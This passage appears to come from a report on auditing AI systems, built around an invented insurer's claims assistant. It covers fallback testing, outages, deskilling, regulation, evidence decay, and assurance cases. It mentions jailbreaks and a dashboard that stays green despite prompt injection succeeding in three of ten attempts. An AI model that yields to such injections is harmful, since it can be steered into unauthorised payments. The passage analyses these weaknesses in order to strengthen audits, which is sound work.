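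### Testing a fallback

Auditors usually start by reading the fallback plan, but this gives weak evidence that the fallback would work. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the plan covers outages at AI providers, describes the switch to other models or to people, and includes the provider's contact details. A plan can meet all these criteria even if nobody has ever tried the switch.

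Records of past fallback activations are better evidence because they come from real failures. The auditor takes the year's outages from the supplier's status page and looks for a matching activation in the insurer's records. If there is none, the outage may have been too short to matter, or the switch to the fallback may have failed. The auditor should take the times from system logs, since a report written the next day may make the response look better than it was.

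A live exercise gives the strongest evidence. A two-hour delay does little harm to a claim for a broken vase, so the invented insurer can afford to run one on its real system:

1. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, an engineer blocks the connection to the model's supplier. The handlers and the claims manager do not know the date in advance.
2. The auditor notes when the alert arrives, when the manager decides to switch, and when a handler opens the first diverted claim.
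3. Every 15 minutes, the auditor counts the claims waiting.
4. The engineer restores the connection at noon. The auditor checks that no claim has disappeared and that the assistant has not paid any claim that a handler already paid.
5. Other handlers rework a random sample of the exercise's claims without seeing the first decisions. The auditor compares the error rate with that of an ordinary week.

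Suppose the first handler opens a diverted claim at 10:52. If claims arrive evenly around the clock, about 360 are waiting by then. The plan assumes handlers process 1,500 claims in a 7.5-hour working day, or 200 an hour. If they manage 150 an hour in the exercise, the insurer should plan for 1,125 a day.

The Cloud Security Alliance expects an exercise at least once a year and after significant changes, using role play or simulation to check that staff know what to do. Some of its criteria also accept tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imagined outage. A tabletop exercise may reveal that nobody has the supplier's phone number, but it won't show that the claims handlers' screens freeze when thousands of claims arrive in their queue.

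Exercises should also include a model that still answers but answers badly, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls degraded performance. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Willison (2025). A fallback that starts only when requests fail would probably not have started, because the service was still responding. To test this, the auditor can put a weaker model into a test copy of the system and see whether the monitoring alerts anyone, and whether that person has the authority to switch to the fallback.

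### A three-day outage

If handlers can process 1,500 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day, a three-day outage leaves

3 × (10,000 − 1,500) = 25,500 claims

waiting. The insurer therefore needs a rule for which claims handlers take first, so that a family with a burst pipe does not wait behind a lost phone.

The backlog lasts longer than the outage. If the assistant works through the 25,500 claims within a day or two of its return and defers the usual 15%, the handlers receive 3,825 extra claims on top of a normal load that already fills their day. With 90 minutes of overtime each, they can process 300 more claims a day, so they need about 13 working days to catch up. A two-hour exercise can't show whether they could keep that up. The auditor would have to look at overtime agreements and at contracts for temporary staff, who also need accounts and training before they can start.

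### Why an unused fallback can fail unnoticed

Customers complain within hours if the insurer's claims assistant stops working, but nobody notices that its backup has failed until the insurer needs it. The backup may fail because an access key expires, for example, or because the backup model's supplier changes its request format.

The time between tests then largely determines how reliable the backup is. Suppose that something breaks it *λ* times a year on average, that only a test reveals the fault, and that engineers repair it at once. With *T* years between tests, the backup is broken for this share of the time:

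1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*)

If the backup breaks once every two years on average, its yearly failure rate *λ* is 0.5. With a yearly test, the backup is broken about 21% of the time, while a monthly test reduces this to about 2%. An insurer that wants the backup broken no more than 5% of the time has to test it about every eleven weeks. The yearly exercise that the Cloud Security Alliance expects is therefore a low minimum for testing the technical switch, though a full rehearsal with all the handlers may be too disruptive to hold more often.

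The insurer can also keep the backup in constant use by sending it 2% of claims every day. An expired key would then show up within minutes. The insurer has to pay two suppliers and keep two sets of instructions up to date, but it gets a running comparison of the two models' decisions.

### When the main system and the fallback fail together

Suppose that the invented insurer's main system is down 1% of the time and its fallback fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail

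0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05% of the time,

which is about 4.4 hours a year. Now suppose that one main failure in ten also disables the fallback, which still fails 5% of the time in the other nine. Both then fail

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.00145, or about 0.145% of the time,

which is nearly 13 hours a year. Cutting the fallback's own failure rate from 5% to 1% would lower the result to 0.109%. The insurer would gain more by removing shared causes. If only one main failure in fifty disabled the fallback, the result would be 0.069%, even with the 5% failure rate.

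The insurer is unlikely to learn from its own history what fraction of outages also disable the fallback. If the fallback worked in all of ten past outages, the sampling formula for a clean result still gives an upper limit of about 26% for that fraction, at 95% confidence. Auditors therefore list what the main system and the fallback each need, identify the items they share, and switch off each shared item in a test copy.

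Products with different names may run on the same company's models. On 23 November 2026, errors affected Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). A company that used one Claude model and planned to fall back on a cheaper one, or on another vendor's product built on Claude, could have lost both at once.

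Suppliers can also depend on the same network company. In November 2025, a major outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*). Other shared causes of failure are inside the organisation. If the invented insurer's policy library or sign-in service fails, neither its handlers nor the assistant can work on claims.

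Research on AI audits may have paid too little attention to outside suppliers. For *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to assess them. The practitioners' comments led the researchers to add one more, on external components and supply chains.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

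ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all went down at once on 3 September 2026. Outages of AI services are common, but it was unusual for all three to fail together, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Anthropic began investigating errors in Claude at 13:26 UTC and Grok's problems began four minutes later, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap*. At 14:43, a routing error began keeping some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and engineers put a fix in place at 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Claude recovered at 16:16 and Grok about three and a half hours after its problems began. All three services therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes.

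If each service were down 1% of the time and they failed independently, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. A company should be wary of assuming that independence, although one morning of simultaneous outages doesn't prove a shared cause.

Two of the outages are plausibly linked. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, as reported in ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause.

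OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's first spell of errors to a routing fault. That does not fit some users' theory that people locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it, although ChatGPT had a second spell of errors later. Auditors should still consider the risk of overload, because a backup supplier may have enough capacity for its regular customers but not for a competitor's customers as well. The auditor can check whether the contract reserves capacity for the insurer and whether the backup account's limits allow 10,000 claims a day.

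*Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that programmers using AI coding agents during a morning outage could not switch, because all three obvious alternatives were down. Some Codex users also had to pair their mobile devices again afterwards. Status pages give the suppliers' recovery times to the minute, but there is little public information about how their business customers coped. *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, mentions no reported injuries or rights violations from an outage in July 2026, but this does not show how much work customers had to delay.

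### Whether people can take over

Handing work to people is a sound fallback only while they can still do it. The best-known evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding adenomas in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

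Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and retrospective, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. Lost skill alone would not obviously explain that, because the AI should have helped.

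Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, argued that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended scheduling practice without AI and measuring performance separately with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

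*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference that chance could explain. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

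The Norwegian researchers planned their trial in advance and removed the AI completely, so their trial is closer to an outage. But three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23%. The two teams studied different AI products and counted different things. The evidence seems inconsistent, as the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* says.

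Evidence from office work is mixed too. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer-support staff whose AI system suggested answers to them. During occasional outages, staff who had used the system still outperformed colleagues who never had, apparently because they remembered the answers. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which began in spring 2023. The study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work, and less experienced programmers improved. But programmers relied on AI far less in 2023 than they do now, and the study covered only a short period.

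Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, to work without language models for four days. Participants put off tasks, gave some up and accepted lower quality in others. They also often underestimated how long work would take without AI. A manager who guesses that handlers can process 1,500 claims a day may make the same mistake, which is another reason to measure the figure in an exercise.

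None of these studies covers people who have stopped doing a task altogether. The Polish doctors still examined every patient, and the support staff read every suggestion. The hypothetical insurer's handlers see only doubtful claims, and anyone hired since the assistant arrived may never have settled an ordinary one. The insurer could give each handler 20 ordinary claims a week to settle without the assistant. That would take two hours of each handler's week and produce 400 decisions. The auditor could use these to measure speed and errors long before an outage.

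### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, these people must be able to decide not to use the system, to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. The article sets no time limit for stopping the system and does not require anyone to be able to do its work once it stops.

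Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Because backup plans are optional, a provider could argue that its system is resilient enough without one. If a system keeps learning while in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Like the other high-risk rules, neither article applies yet.

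Financial firms face stricter rules, which already apply and cover the hypothetical claims assistant even though it probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. All but the smallest firms must include switching to backup systems in these tests. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must have a sufficiently tested exit plan in case the supplier fails. Before signing a contract for such a service, they must consider whether they could easily replace the supplier and whether they already depend on it through other contracts. An insurer that buys two products built on one company's models should discover this shared dependence at that point, if it asks both vendors whose model they use.

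In the UK, banks and insurers must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the longest disruption they consider tolerable. Since March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios, including the failure of a supplier. An auditor can test fallback procedures against this limit. If an insurer promised a decision on every urgent claim within 48 hours, the auditor could use the handlers' speed in a live exercise to calculate whether they would still meet that deadline on the third day of an outage.

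## When earlier evidence stops describing the system

Suppose the insurer's auditor examines the claims assistant from January to December, and the bank reads the report the following March. By then the insurer may have rewritten the standing instructions, replaced 40 policy wordings and moved to a newer model. The report still describes last year's system accurately, but the bank wants to know about the one paying claims now. Companies often cover this gap with a letter from their own management stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor has not tested that statement.

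Rules usually set a fixed period for which audit evidence stays valid. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. But an AI system can change the day after the audit, or stay the same for two years. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" and points out that a claim about a system can become outdated without the system failing a test.

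### Changes behind an unchanged name

The insurer knows about its own changes but may not know when the model's supplier changes something. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models read a start-up's pitch and decide whether to invest and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the suppliers had retired two of them, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service used for the test.

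The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, which is supposed to identify a fixed version. When Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts, the extra money it gave founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, and it no longer favored French names over white American ones. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would explain, although no single change passed the strictest statistical test. The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed its servers or settings, or replaced the model, and the 2025 responses did not include a record of which model answered.

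Facchini also read the public terms of five model developers and one hosting company. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model. The companies' stated notice periods range from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the six in their policies. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, and the old name still works, so a customer who doesn't read the changelog could miss the switch.

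Customers can watch for such changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models. Each request asked for one token and the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests a change in the model, or in the software or hardware that runs it. The test found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints in just over four months. The rate was 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. At those rates, if changes come at random, an endpoint has an 11% chance of going a year unchanged at Fireworks and a 45% chance at Chutes.

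Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but many services don't reveal the probabilities. For those services, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which two answers are almost tied, because even a tiny change in the model changes which one is more likely (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). Neither method shows whether a change affects flood claims, so the insurer has to rerun its own tests to find out.

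### Six conditions for reusing a test result

Rerunning every test after every change is safe but expensive, so organisations reuse earlier results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out when they can do so safely. In their scheme, each test leaves a signed record, and software called a release gate checks the records before a new version goes live. An old record counts for the new version only if it meets six conditions:

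1. The signer has authority to certify that particular test.
2. The requirements for the test are the same as before, including its maximum age and its list of inputs.
3. The system's intended use, setting and risk level are the same.
4. Every listed input is unchanged, which the gate checks by comparing hashes.
5. The record has not expired.
6. The system passed.

Suppose the insurer in our example tested the assistant on flood claims in March. The result still counts if engineers redesign the payment screen in May. But if the underwriters change the flood policy wording, the fourth condition fails and someone has to repeat the test.

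The fourth condition covers only listed inputs. The assistant's search software might also use a synonym file that maps "the river came in" to "flood". If nobody listed that file and an engineer deletes the entry, the assistant may stop finding the exclusion, even though the March result still meets all six conditions. A model on a supplier's servers creates a similar gap even when it is listed, because the insurer can compare only its name.

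Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built such a gate and compared it with two simpler ones. The simplest releases a version once it has passed every test the planning software scheduled. The second requires a signed pass for every mandatory test and checks that the current policy applies, but it doesn't check who signed or which version they tested.

| Fault or manipulation | Scheduled tests only | Signatures only | All six conditions |
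|---|---|---|---|
| The planning software skips a test that new data made necessary | Released | Released | Blocked |
| The evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Someone edits a failed result into a pass | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| The model's own team signs its test | Released | Released | Blocked |
| The evidence has expired | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
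| The policy changes just before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| A team submits a high-risk system as low-risk | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Nobody ran a mandatory test | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| An unlisted input changes | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate blocked eight of the nine, while the simpler gates blocked one and three. The researchers chose the scenarios themselves and assumed that nobody had stolen a signing key or tampered with the gate. Even so, none of the gates could catch the unlisted input.

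### A replay of 714 public pipelines

To find out how often such lists are incomplete, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC). This tool reruns a pipeline stage, such as data cleaning or evaluation, only if the stage's definition or one of its listed inputs has changed. They treated each stage as a test and its output as the evidence.

They replayed 38,083 commits (saved changes) from 714 pipelines. For each commit, they worked out which stages DVC would rerun and which stages the commit had actually affected. They identified the affected stages with static analysis, in which a program reads code without running it. The program followed every import (an instruction to load code from another file) and looked for the names of settings files.

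Reusing earlier results avoided 83.4% of stage runs. In 3.3% of commits, however, DVC's rule would have reused at least one outdated result, and 218 pipelines (31%) had at least one such commit. Evaluation stages were the worst affected, with 4.9% of their reused results outdated, compared with 2.0% for data preparation. An auditor would rely most on evaluation stages because they produce the test scores.

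An outdated result can still be correct. The researchers examined 40 of the flagged cases by hand and found a real unlisted input in 36. In 14 of those, the change had plausibly altered the output, for example because someone had rewritten a system prompt. In the other 22, the change was harmless, such as the addition of a constant that nothing used. The remaining four were false positives from the analysis program. If the 40 cases are typical, about 1.2% of all commits (3.3% × 14/40) reused a result that a fresh run would probably have changed.

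One of the pipelines estimates home values for the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois. Until August 2024, its lists left out the scripts that the stages run. One of these, the evaluation script, uses the estimated values to measure how evenly the office assesses homes. In January 2024, someone corrected a line in it that had capped the values at 1 instead of stopping them from falling below 1. Because the script was not on the list, DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the office listed its scripts and in none of the 141 afterwards, but it does not show that the office ever relied on an outdated figure.

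Software can add the imported code to each list automatically. The researchers compared this remedy with several others.

| What triggers a rerun | Share of stage runs needed | Commits with an outdated result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed input changes | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| A listed input or imported code changes | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
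| Any of these or the software environment changes | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A listed input changes, or any file that no stage lists | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The software environment includes the versions of the programming libraries that a stage uses. Adding imports removes most of the known errors for very little extra work. Adding the environment takes more work, and static analysis can't determine how many changes to the environment matter.

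Public projects include coursework and hobby projects, and a commit is not the same as a release, so companies' figures could be better or worse. Static analysis misses data stored outside the project and files whose names a program works out while running, so the true share of outdated results is probably higher, although some imports it counts make no difference. The researchers reran the stages in 40 flagged cases to confirm them, but only three gave usable results, and the output had changed in one of those. Many of the others failed because a file or software package was missing, which also suggests that the lists were incomplete.

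### Rerunning a random tenth

An organisation can also look for missing inputs by rerunning some of the tests whose results it would otherwise reuse. If it reruns a share *ρ* of them at random, and a missing input affects *n* releases, the chance that no rerun catches it is

(1 − *ρ*)ⁿ

If 10% of reused tests are rerun and ten releases are affected, the chance that the reruns miss all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance falls below 5% once 29 releases are affected.

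The formula holds only if a rerun always exposes the problem. If only 35% of the changes alter the output, as in the sample of 40, each release has a 3.5% chance of exposing the missing input, so there is about a 70% chance that ten releases will not expose it.

In the replay, rerunning 10% of reused stages and listing each missing input when it was found reduced the number of affected commits by only 22%, because developers kept adding new unlisted files. Listing all imports from the start reduced it by 87%. A discrepancy in a rerun is therefore a reason to rebuild the whole input list automatically. If the insurer added only the missing file, an auditor should check for others.

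### Matching changes to evidence

Change management is the set of rules for approving, testing and recording changes. To test it, the auditor samples changes from the list in the deployment software, because the insurer's own register may omit some. For each change, the auditor identifies the tests that depended on the changed part and checks that someone reran them before release.

In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. The invented insurer might apply this as follows.

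| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| New flood wording | Tests on flood claims, comparison of the library with the register | Tests of the €500 limit |
| Edited standing instructions | All tests of the assistant's decisions | Access review, tests of the €500 limit |
| New model, or an alarm about the old one | Tests of decisions, monitoring and rollback | Access review, tests of the €500 limit |
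| New payment software | Tests of the limit, the daily cap and the stop button | Tests of which claims the assistant approves |
| Half the handlers leave | Tests of human review and of the fallback | Comparison of the library with the register |

Evidence about controls outside the model survives several of these changes, which is one reason to expect it to last longer than model tests.

Nobody has tested Srivastava's scheme in practice, and it does not account for many small changes adding up. An insurer that edits one sentence of its instructions every week may have rewritten them within a year without ever making a change big enough to require a new test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that assurance lapse automatically after a material change, but notes that people must still agree on what counts as material. The insurer could instead measure the effect of each edit by rerunning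 the 200 saved claims from its rollback test, and repeat the full test if more than five decisions have changed since the last full test. Running the claims several times without any edit would show whether five changes could arise by chance.

### Continuous auditing

Some researchers want to replace the yearly audit with software that collects evidence continuously and updates the conclusion after every change. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue that AI agents leave little alternative, because a company may run hundreds of them, some of which exist for only seconds, and there are too few auditors to review each one. Lupo and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where companies have moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring.

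In one method, managers make a claim about a system and break it down into objectives and risks. They tie each risk to automated tests that report success or failure. Software calculates a weighted average of the success rates and compares it with a threshold the managers set.

The paper's worked example is a fictitious firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its data controls score 85% and count for 60% of the total. Its controls on how people use the system score 77% and count for 40%. The overall score is

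0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 ≈ 81.8%

which is above the board's threshold of 80%. The firm therefore gets the rating "Green with Exceptions", even though prompt injection succeeded in three of ten attempts. The failure stays on record and someone has to fix it, but a busy director may see only the colour. If the data controls had scored 100%, prompt injection could have succeeded in eight of ten attempts and the total would still have been 80.8%. For an agent that can make payments, resistance to injection should be a condition that no other score can offset.

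A program that implements the method allows for mandatory tests of this kind. In *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the program to RepoAudit, an AI tool that searches code for bugs. When they switched RepoAudit to another model, the program withdrew the old evidence and reported "Inconclusive" until it had results for the new model. After a policy change, it updated one conclusion in 1.1 milliseconds and 1,000 in 1.62 seconds.

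Those times cover only the recalculation from stored evidence, and the 1,000 cases were copies of a single case. The experiment did not test whether RepoAudit found the right bugs, and the researchers acknowledge that their software can't correct a wrong finding. The software can also respond only to changes it observes, so it would probably have kept the old evidence if a supplier had altered a model without changing its name, as may have happened with GPT-4.1.

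### What automated checks miss

Automated collection fixes a weakness of sampling. A program that counts log entries can raise an alarm within an hour of the log failing, whereas a yearly sample would probably miss a three-day gap. The program can also check every payment and every change of access rights, and staff do not have to gather the evidence before the auditor's visit.

But a program checks only what someone thought to measure. In Facchini's study, the advantage of an elite university among founders who received money fell from about €30,000 with one DeepSeek model to €9,000 with its successor, while the gap in the chance of getting any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A monitor that tracked only the amounts would have shown an improvement.

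Some failures leave no useful digital trace. A log can show that a handler opened the policy and spent four minutes on a claim, but the handler may have spent that time on the phone. An auditor who sits with the handlers may hear that everyone shares one password on night shifts, a problem that no program was set up to detect. If automated checks replace such visits, the audit loses its best chance of finding unexpected problems.

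The evidence may be unreliable. Lupo, Vo and Locke's method does not verify the test results it uses, and critics have accused some automated compliance platforms of producing false evidence. A broken connection can also produce false evidence if the dashboard keeps showing the last good result. Under Srivastava's rule, a lack of reports from an unmonitored part of a system never counts as evidence of safety.

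The auditor therefore has to test the collecting software too. In a test copy, the auditor can switch off the second approval for changes, disconnect the payment log and replace the model. The dashboard should report the missing approval as a failed control, the disconnected log as missing evidence and the evidence about the old model as expired. The auditor should also find out who can edit the thresholds and the list of tests, because someone under pressure to keep the dashboard green could delete the test that fails.

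## How passed checks are argued to justify trust

Suppose the evidence is current and the invented insurer has passed every test. The policy library matches the register, the handlers caught the planted errors, and the switch from the claims assistant to people worked. The bank still has to decide whether the assistant settles its customers' claims correctly. Most of the tests did not measure that, so the bank needs an argument linking the test results to the correctness of the assistant's decisions.

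### An assurance case for the claims assistant

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, through smaller claims and stated assumptions. The method comes from safety-critical engineering, where it is called a safety case. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can point to the line that seems wrong.

For the invented assistant, the top claim might be that at least 98% of the payments it approves are for the amount due under the policy. Four sub-claims support it.

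| Area | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The assistant reads the approved wording in force on the date of the damage | Comparison of all 1,200 wordings with the register, version check on 59 claims | The search software finds the relevant clause |
| Access | Nobody can change the assistant, or make it exceed its limits, without approval | Account review, tests of the €500 limit and the daily cap | The account list is complete |
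| Output monitoring | Staff find and correct wrong decisions | Staff caught all 29 planted errors | Real errors resemble the planted ones |
| Fallback | People can take over when the assistant fails | Two-hour live exercise, rollback test | Someone notices the failure |

The argument from the sub-claims to the top claim also assumes that the system in use is the one the auditor tested, and that the four areas cover every important way a payment can be wrong. Because the sub-claims are all about controls and the top claim is about decisions, accepting the second assumption means accepting that an assistant with working controls also decides correctly.

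A rough calculation shows how much this step can lower the bank's confidence in the top claim. If the bank is 95% sure of each sub-claim and its doubts are independent, it can be about 81% sure that all four hold (0.95⁴). Suppose it also thinks that an assistant with four sound areas has a 70% chance of meeting the 98% target. The argument then supports the top claim with a probability of about 57% (0.81 × 0.7). More testing of the controls could raise that to 70% at most.

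### A system that passes and is still wrong

Suppose the invented insurer's policy promises "new for old", so a customer whose ten-year-old lamp breaks gets the price of a new one. The only exception is for clothes and bed linen. The assistant misreads it and deducts wear and tear from everything older than five years. Each day, 800 of its 6,000 payments are too low by an average of €45, which costs customers €36,000 in total.

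All four areas can pass their checks even though the assistant misreads a policy clause. The assistant received the right policy wording, and nobody tampered with it. Every payment was below the limit. The log is complete, but the second model that checks the outputs misreads the clause in the same way. Handlers who review a random sample check whether the policy covers the item, and the assistant's explanation of the deduction reads well. The population stability index stays near zero because the assistant has made the mistake since its first day, including during the reference month. The fallback works, but nobody has a reason to start it, and the previous version of the model has the same fault. Few customers complain because most don't know what they should have received.

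The monitoring was badly designed, as a defender of the audit could point out, because a good review would check the amounts. But the auditor planted only errors about whether to pay, and would have had to anticipate this mistake to plant one like it.

An auditor can test the assistant directly without having to guess the mistake. The auditor picks 59 payments at random, and the underwriters who wrote the policy work out each amount without seeing the assistant's figure. About eight of their amounts would differ from the assistant's, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 4,600. If the assistant were sound, 149 correct payments in a row would support the top claim with 95% confidence. Checking those payments would take 15 hours at six minutes each.

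### The case for control evidence

Auditors spend months on controls even though 15 hours of work can test the top claim directly. One reason is that a test of decisions describes only a particular model on the claims it received. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three levels of audit at companies that develop the most advanced models. Model-level audits test a model's behaviour and abilities. System-level audits cover access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response and the protection of model weights. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and who can overrule them.

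Gomez and colleagues expect evidence from model-level audits to go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Logging and access controls change more slowly, usually when engineers decide to change them. System-level audits are also cheaper, because auditors can use established methods from IT and security audits, while model tests require scarce specialists and can delay a release. Some risks also lie outside the model's behaviour, such as theft of its weights, which a model can't prevent by refusing harmful requests.

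These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements from completed audits, but they are consistent with the evidence that a model can change while keeping the same name.

Controls also matter for rare disasters. To show by random sampling that a certain kind of error affects fewer than one claim in a million, an auditor would need about three million claims without that error, or 300 days of the invented assistant's work. A daily cap in the payment system starts limiting losses on the first day, whatever the error is.

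Another argument is practical. After two empirical studies, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber concluded that AI certification will rely mainly on analysing how companies build their systems. They found that formal verification and methods for explaining a model's outputs can help, but do not solve certification's existing problems.

### The case against it

Critics answer that a control is only a means to an end. An insurer limits access and reviews outputs so that customers get the right payments, and only the payments show whether it succeeded. Gomez and colleagues partly agree. A system-level audit can show whether a company would detect a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. It therefore can't show how much risk the controls have to handle, or whether the company should have released the model at all.

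Good paperwork can also hide failing controls. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax. The company had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

Incentives make this worse. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that competitive pressure may tempt AI developers to misstate their systems' performance or exaggerate their commitment to responsible practice, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. A company that knows auditors will look for signed approvals has a reason to produce signatures, whether or not anyone reads what they sign. At the hypothetical insurer, a manager could meet a target for reviewed claims by having handlers spend less time on each.

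But tests of outcomes also have critics. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Birhane and colleagues, who found that AI audits rarely lead to accountability. One reason they gave was that auditors concentrate on models' outputs and learn too little about the organisations behind them. An auditor who finds the wear-and-tear mistake but doesn't ask why nobody noticed it may find a different mistake next year.

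### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Tests of decisions and tests of controls depend on each other. The result on 149 payments is weak evidence if the auditor drew them from an incomplete log, or if an engineer can later replace the model without approval. Tests of controls address both problems, while tests of decisions show whether the controls are designed to catch the right mistakes.

They also tend to fail in different ways. Control tests miss errors that nobody designed a control to catch, while decision tests miss rare events, attacks that haven't happened yet and changes made after the test. An organisation that uses both is more likely to catch each kind of problem, provided the tests don't both miss the same ones. If the insurer's handlers misread the policy in the same way as the assistant, their answers would confirm its mistake, so the underwriters should work out the correct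 amounts.

Gomez and colleagues favour audits that combine all three of their levels, although these cost the most. The UK government similarly writes that there will "never be a silver bullet for AI assurance" and recommends combining several techniques, with fewer for low-risk systems.

For a few sub-claims, a mathematical proof can replace sampling. In formal verification, an engineer writes the software and the required property as logical formulas. A program called a solver then checks whether the property holds for every possible input. If it doesn't, the solver produces an input that breaks it. An engineer could probably prove that the invented payment system never pays more than €500 on one claim. Proving that the assistant reads policies correctly would require a formula for the correct reading of every clause, which nobody has.

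### Carnegie Mellon's early tests

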